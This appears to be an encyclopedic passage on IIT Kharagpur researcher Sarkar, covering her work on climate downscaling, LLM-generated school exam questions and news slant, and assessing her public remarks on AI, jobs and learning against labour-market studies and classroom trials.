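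Misra and his co-authors say the model captures patterns in both space and time. *Augmented Convolutional LSTMs for Generation of High-Resolution Climate Change Projections* (2020) says it captures only patterns in time, and found no earlier downscaling method that captured both. The team's later change of method supports that reading. In *Statistical downscaling of high-resolution precipitation in India* (2024), Misra, Sarkar and colleagues switched to a convolutional version of the network, which processes a sequence of maps and so keeps track of which places are neighbours. By 2025 other researchers were comparing several image-sharpening networks on the same task for India. All these methods learn from past weather, which is a weakness because the link between large-scale conditions and local rain may change as the climate warms.

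Sarkar's *Publications* list at IIT Kharagpur also includes studies that estimate groundwater storage from satellite images of vegetation, find truck stops in GPS records and divide highways into sections by traffic speed.

### Writing school questions with language models

Sarkar's most recent work uses large language models to write exam questions. Her co-authors are Subhankar Maity, from the institute's AI department, and Aniket Deroy, from computer science. They first built EduProbe, a dataset of school-level questions, because existing collections did not suit descriptive and reasoning questions. *Harnessing the Power of Prompt-based Techniques for Generating School-Level Questions* (Maity, Deroy and Sarkar, 2023) introduced the dataset.

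Multiple-choice questions are harder to write than they look, since the wrong options, or distractors, must be believable. Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2024), in *A Novel Multi-Stage Prompting Approach for Language Agnostic MCQ Generation using GPT*, divided the job into four requests to the model:

1. Paraphrase the passage, three times over, to get some variety.
2. Extract keywords from each paraphrase.
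3. Write a question whose answer is one of the keywords.
4. Write three plausible distractors for that question and answer.

The alternative was to request everything in a single prompt. The team used text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now obsolete, on 850 passages in each of four languages. They also tried adding one finished example to the prompts for questions and distractors.

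Their automatic scores measured how similar each distractor was to the right answer. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, using four stages instead of one prompt raised the score from 0.68 to 0.73 in English, 0.69 to 0.70 in German, 0.60 to 0.66 in Hindi and 0.59 to 0.63 in Bengali. Good distractors resemble the answer, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good distractor, since a copy of the answer would score 1.

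The comparison may also have put the single prompt at a disadvantage. The team capped the models' replies at 50 tokens and mentions no higher limit for the single prompt, which had to produce a question, an answer and three distractors in one reply. These models needed several tokens for most Hindi and Bengali words, so a 50-token limit would often cut the reply short.

For a human judgement, one native speaker per language rated 400 questions from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). These are the average ratings for the four-stage method with one example:

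| Language | Grammar | Answerability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.47 | 4.42 | 3.75 |
| German | 4.32 | 4.37 | 3.89 |
| Hindi | 3.34 | 3.17 | 2.78 |
| Bengali | 3.27 | 2.98 | 2.62 |

In one example of the method's failures, the model ran two Bengali questions together. The passage was about Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket, and the model asked in a single sentence what is said about the rocket and which American agency had developed it. The options were SpaceX, NASA, Blue Origin and Raptor, which is a SpaceX engine.

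Maity and colleagues attribute the weak results in Hindi and Bengali to the small amount of text in those languages in the models' training data. That is probably the main reason, but the token limit may have contributed, since it also applied to the paraphrases that the later stages depended on.

The example raised every rating, usually by about a tenth of a point. Each language had only one rater, whose mood could account for a change that small. The raters also saw no questions from the single prompt, so their scores measure how good the questions were but not whether the four stages improved them.

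The team then studied the kind of thinking that questions require. Bloom's revised taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. In *How Effective is GPT-4 Turbo in Generating School-Level Questions from Textbooks*, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2024) gave the model passages from India's national NCERT textbooks and asked it to write questions without showing it any examples. The model could write questions that required more than recall, and it did best at the "understand" level. Human and automatic scores mostly matched on a question's complexity but differed on its quality.

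The newest results come from two 2025 papers. In one, *Can large language models meet the challenge of generating school-level questions?*, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar asked five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Llama-3.1-405B, to write a complete set of questions on each textbook passage. This is closer to a teacher's job than writing questions one at a time. Every question in a set can be faultless and still concern only the first paragraph, so the raters judged how well the set covered the passage as well as grammar, usefulness, relevance and answerability. Putting eight examples in the prompt improved the ratings and brought the questions closer to the intended level of Bloom's taxonomy.

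This result is useful for teachers, who could write eight good questions once and reuse them with every passage. But the ratings measure only how a question reads. Someone would have to give the questions to pupils to learn whether they separate those who understood the passage from those who didn't.

In the other paper, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025) tested whether a model writes better questions when it can look things up. A passage in a history textbook may assume facts from an earlier chapter, and a model that sees only the passage may write a vague question or get a detail wrong. The team used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for related text and gives it to the model along with the passage. They compared this with giving GPT-4 a few examples, and with a hybrid of the two.

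GPT-4 with examples and the hybrid both beat retrieval alone. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because the retrieval system used BART, a much smaller and older model than GPT-4. The comparison between examples alone and the hybrid is more informative. Human raters put the hybrid ahead on most criteria but not on answerability. One plausible reason is that the extra text leads the model to generate questions about things that aren't in the pupil's own passage.

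Other researchers have since added a step that the four-stage method lacked. In *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025), a small language model writes many questions and then their answer options one at a time, and a second stage discards weak questions. Such a check could have caught the Starship question. In *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context*, Uçar, Aldabe and colleagues argue that research on demanding questions has relied too heavily on Bloom's taxonomy and on English. They base their prompts on other frameworks, including one that has pupils make a claim, give evidence and explain how the evidence supports the claim.

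The models in all of Sarkar's studies are well behind current ones. The grammatical errors in Hindi and Bengali are the result most likely to be out of date, but better grammar alone would not make a question worth asking.

### Slant in the news

Alapan Kuila has worked with Sarkar on news analysis since at least 2017, at first on extracting events from reports in Indian languages. By 2022 they were examining which politicians and groups get space in an article, looking for signs of party preference.

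In *Analyzing Sentiment Polarity Reduction in News Presentation* (2024), Kuila, Sarkar and their co-authors tried two ways of toning down emotional wording. One replaces, inserts or deletes words, using a language model to suggest changes that fit the sentence, and searches for a version with a more neutral sentiment score. The other uses ChatGPT to rewrite the sentence. In an invented example, "The minister slammed the disastrous plan" might become "The minister criticised the plan". Both methods reduced the sentiment while keeping most of the text.

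Toning down the wording removes only one kind of slant. A newspaper can favour a party in calm prose through the stories it runs and the people it quotes, which the 2022 work tried to measure. Rewriting can also remove information, making the report less accurate if the minister did call the plan disastrous.

Language models may also add their own bias. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) tested this by putting the names of 1,319 politicians into the same news sentences and having models rate how positive each sentence was about the person named. Although only the name differed, every model tested sometimes gave different ratings. Using invented names reduced the problem. Hiding politicians' names before a model scores the text may therefore be a simple precaution for research like Kuila and Sarkar's.

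Slant also depends on the country. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compares human and model judgements of political news, but its prompt describes the model as a classifier of bias in the United States, where the split between left and right differs from the divisions in Indian party politics. Researchers have begun to build test collections closer to Sarkar's languages. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) covers Bengali news, and *You Are What You Read* (2026) covers Hindi.

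## Public views on AI, jobs and learning

Sarkar expressed her views on AI beyond her own research most clearly in a talk to students in Calcutta in early 2019 and a short video from September 2026. She was speaking to learners both times, so her claims are broad, and news reports of both mix her words with paraphrase.

### Who controls technology

The Calcutta Management Association organised the talk with The Telegraph, a Calcutta newspaper. Sarkar spoke about how AI, robotics and internet-connected devices would affect business and society. The Telegraph's *Tech a tool, not boss* (2019) appeared on Saturday 2 March and says she spoke on Monday, presumably 25 February. It also calls her head of both the computer science department and the AI centre, which is the best evidence that she held the two posts at once.

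According to the newspaper, Sarkar told the students that technology had never displaced humans, despite repeated fears that it would, and that people decide how to use it. She also said that plenty of dangerous technology already existed and that the outcome "depends on the checks and balances we put in place".

The Telegraph's report names no particular law or safeguard. Without one, the claim is hard to dispute and also hard to test.

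Researchers at IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI made more specific proposals in their October 2026 white paper, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*. According to IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026), their proposed remedies depend on why an employer automates. If a firm automates to cut costs, they want support for the workers who have to move. If regulation is the reason, they want clear liability rules before anyone deploys the system.

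Sarkar's historical point holds for humanity as a whole, since no technology has ended the need for human work, but technology has hurt particular groups. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, cite research showing that industrial automation in the Netherlands displaced existing workers, while robots in Germany mainly hurt young people seeking their first jobs. That contrast fits her view that technology alone does not determine the outcome.

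Indian policy researchers take a similar position. *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, from the Delhi think tank ICRIER, concludes that AI's effect on employment depends heavily on policy and institutions. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog, presents two scenarios for technology services, which employed 7.5 to 8 million people in 2023. By 2031, employment falls to 6 million if nothing changes or rises to 10 million if India follows the roadmap. These are scenarios in a document promoting that plan, so they are weak evidence that policy could make so large a difference.

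The "we" in Sarkar's remark also covers people with very different amounts of power. A graduate applying for a first programming job has no say in whether the employer buys an AI coding assistant. At the large companies Raymond and Dillon studied, legal, security and purchasing staff had to approve these tools.

The reports of the talk and the video include no view from Sarkar on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), the risk of human extinction or any specific regulation. A brief search in English also found none, but she may have discussed these subjects elsewhere, perhaps in Bengali or Hindi.

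The American news site Truthout has an author page with her name and her job at Kharagpur. That isn't enough to credit her with any journalism, because other people share her name and the site may have attached her description to someone else's byline.

### Routine work and first jobs

"Routine jobs will be replaced by automation," Sarkar said in the same talk. She expected the jobs that followed to demand more preparation, education and communication, so she advised the students to keep learning after college. She also wanted education to move away from rote learning, because much of what students memorise is obsolete within a few years, while critical thinking, creativity and the ability to learn last longer.

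ChatGPT appeared more than three years later, and job advertisements since then partly support her view. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* sorts occupations by two measures. Exposure is the overlap between the skills a job needs and what generative AI can do. Complementarity is how likely a human is to remain essential, as with a doctor or a teacher. About 22 per cent of South Asian jobs are exposed, but roughly 70 per cent of those are also complementary, leaving 7 per cent of all jobs at higher risk of displacement.

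After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for call-centre agents fell by 24 per cent relative to those for machine operators. Demand also fell for software developers, accountants and proofreaders. Sarkar was therefore right about automation reaching office work such as answering customers' calls, but "routine" is a poor guide to which jobs are at risk. Developing software often isn't routine, but a language model can write code. It can't load a machine, although operating one is routine by most definitions.

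The share of jobs at risk looks smaller still for India alone. A World Bank Group executive director put it at slightly over 4 per cent, compared with a mid-teens percentage in most developed economies (Times of Oman, *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption*, 2026). One reason is that 43 per cent of Indian workers are in agriculture, according to labour force figures the columnist Pokharna cites in *AI and the vanishing first job* (2026).

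Students like those at the Calcutta talk are more exposed to AI than the average worker, because many hope to enter software or business services. The World Bank estimates that generative AI reduced monthly job listings by around 20 per cent in the South Asian white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and most replaceable by it. Entry-level workers were among the hardest hit. In its slides, the World Bank (2026) also reports that firms handling outsourced business services adopted AI quickly while their exports surged and younger workers lost jobs.

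Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring, and firms that buy AI may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect recruitment. Raymond and Dillon addressed the second problem by following 5,414 multinational firms that already kept their code on GitHub when it launched its AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, for companies in January 2023. Microsoft, where Dillon works, owns GitHub. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed, and a review was a convenient time to add Copilot. Firms with early reviews were therefore more likely to get it early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

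A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than one still waiting for review, and its monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6 per cent lower. Since the reviews changed the timing of adoption at only about one firm in five, the effect at those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduced their quarterly technical hiring by 29 per cent, and their hiring of junior software engineers by about 40 per cent. They found no clear fall in the hiring of experienced engineers and no increase in departures.

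In the same data, a review reduced technical hiring in India by an estimated 6 per cent among 4,509 firms that already had staff there, against 3 per cent in the firms' home countries. The estimate for India is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 36 per cent. The data end in June 2025, and Copilot in those years mostly completed code and answered questions. Newer tools that carry out whole programming tasks could have a larger effect.

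AI is only one reason for the weak job market. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to other causes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. One study it covers found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. In another, Iscenko and Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior roles had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. A general slowdown is harder on young people because more of them are looking for a first job. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes the entry-level cuts in Indian IT to over-hiring after the pandemic as well as automation.

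The IIT Madras white paper raises a problem that Sarkar's talk, as reported, did not address. Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026) reports that the paper's researchers describe junior roles as an "apprenticeship", in which tasks that are each of little value teach the judgement needed for a senior job. Sarkar presented routine work as something to prepare to leave behind, but many graduates have learned their jobs by doing it. If AI does those tasks, employers have to find another way to train their future experts.

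The white paper doesn't show how often this happens. Its researchers examined occupations from law to sanitation and found that tasks in each had been automated or rearranged, but none of the occupations had simply disappeared. They call the resulting categories hypotheses, which they plan to test through field research with employers and workers. The claim that young Indians are losing their training ground is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the loss.

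Sarkar's advice to keep learning fits what happened to experienced engineers in Raymond and Dillon's data. After a contract review, the people firms hired into experienced software roles had about 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree. Firms hired fewer beginners, but the qualifications and experience of those they hired did not detectably change, so there is little sign that another certificate would have helped a junior applicant. The data do not cover creativity or critical thinking, the qualities Sarkar recommended.

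Ashoka University's *India's Jobs in Transition* supports her emphasis on skills over credentials. The extra pay that education brings is declining in India, and the report recommends transferable skills and practice with AI tools. That advice is sensible for one student, but if every applicant follows it, they will still be competing for the same number of entry-level jobs.

### Explanation and understanding

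Sarkar discussed learning again in a video that IIT Kharagpur shared on X in September 2026, when she no longer headed the department or the AI centre. IANS's *AI has not made hard work optional* (2026), published on 28 September, presents her remarks as answers to three common myths.

Her first point was that AI can explain something instantly without the student coming to understand it, and that understanding comes from trying to solve a problem, failing and adjusting. "Getting stalled is failure," she said, but a student who wrestles with a problem and solves it gains something to use in new situations. She also said that AI "has reduced the effort but not made hard work optional".

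That last remark seems to conflict with another in the same video, that learning takes as much effort as before. She probably meant that AI makes it easier to finish a task but not to learn from it. Researchers can test that distinction by letting students practise with AI and then taking it away.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam with no help. The researchers assigned classes at random to one of three kinds of practice:

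| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | – | – |
| GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| GPT-4 set up as a tutor | 127 per cent higher | About the same |

The tutor version had solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Pupils with the ordinary chat window often just asked for the solution. Their exam scores were lower, but they did not think they had learned less.

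The result for the ordinary chat window strongly supports Sarkar's first point. The size of the effect may be out of date, because GPT-4 got only about half of these problems right and its mistakes may have added to the harm. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, but pupils can copy correct answers as easily as wrong ones.

The results for the tutor version support her view less. It made pupils do more of the thinking, and its hints prevented the harm, but pupils scored no better in the exam than classmates with a textbook.

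A similar gap between results and learning may exist among young programmers. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), on engineering students in India, cites researchers who found that juniors' grades stayed stable while how much they learned diverged. These researchers argue that AI removes the "productive struggle" that once built expertise.

The strongest result in favour of AI comes from a Harvard paper, *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), in which Greg Kestin and colleagues studied 194 students taking an introductory physics course. One week, half the students learned about a topic at home with an AI tutor while the others attended a class built around group problem-solving. The next week they swapped. Judging by tests before and after each lesson, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. They typically spent 49 minutes on the AI lesson, compared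 with 60 in class.

The finding that students learned more in less time challenges the idea that learning takes as much effort as ever. It challenges what Sarkar said about explanations less strongly. Kestin's team wrote step-by-step solutions for the tutor and designed it to take students through one step at a time, so the students still had to work. They were also at a highly selective university and took the test straight after the lesson. Neither trial shows what students remembered months later.

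Some research from before the chatbot era supports her claim that struggle produces transferable knowledge. In a 2021 review, Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies that compared attempting problems before instruction with receiving the instruction first. Students who attempted the problems first did better by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile. But instruction first worked better for children in roughly the second to fifth grades, and for general skills not tied to one subject. A student who struggles with mechanics may therefore understand mechanics better without becoming better at solving problems in general.

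Students in those studies also received instruction after they had struggled, which matches Sarkar's view that struggle is useful if students get help before they give up.

IIT Kharagpur announced a project with that aim alongside her video. The institute runs the National Digital Library of India, an online collection of study material, and through it is working with Fermi AI on a tool to guide students as they think through problems themselves. The institute says it is doing this because one-to-one academic support is hard to provide on a large scale. IANS does not report a launch date, trial results or any role for Sarkar, whose published work with language models is about writing exam questions, not tutoring.
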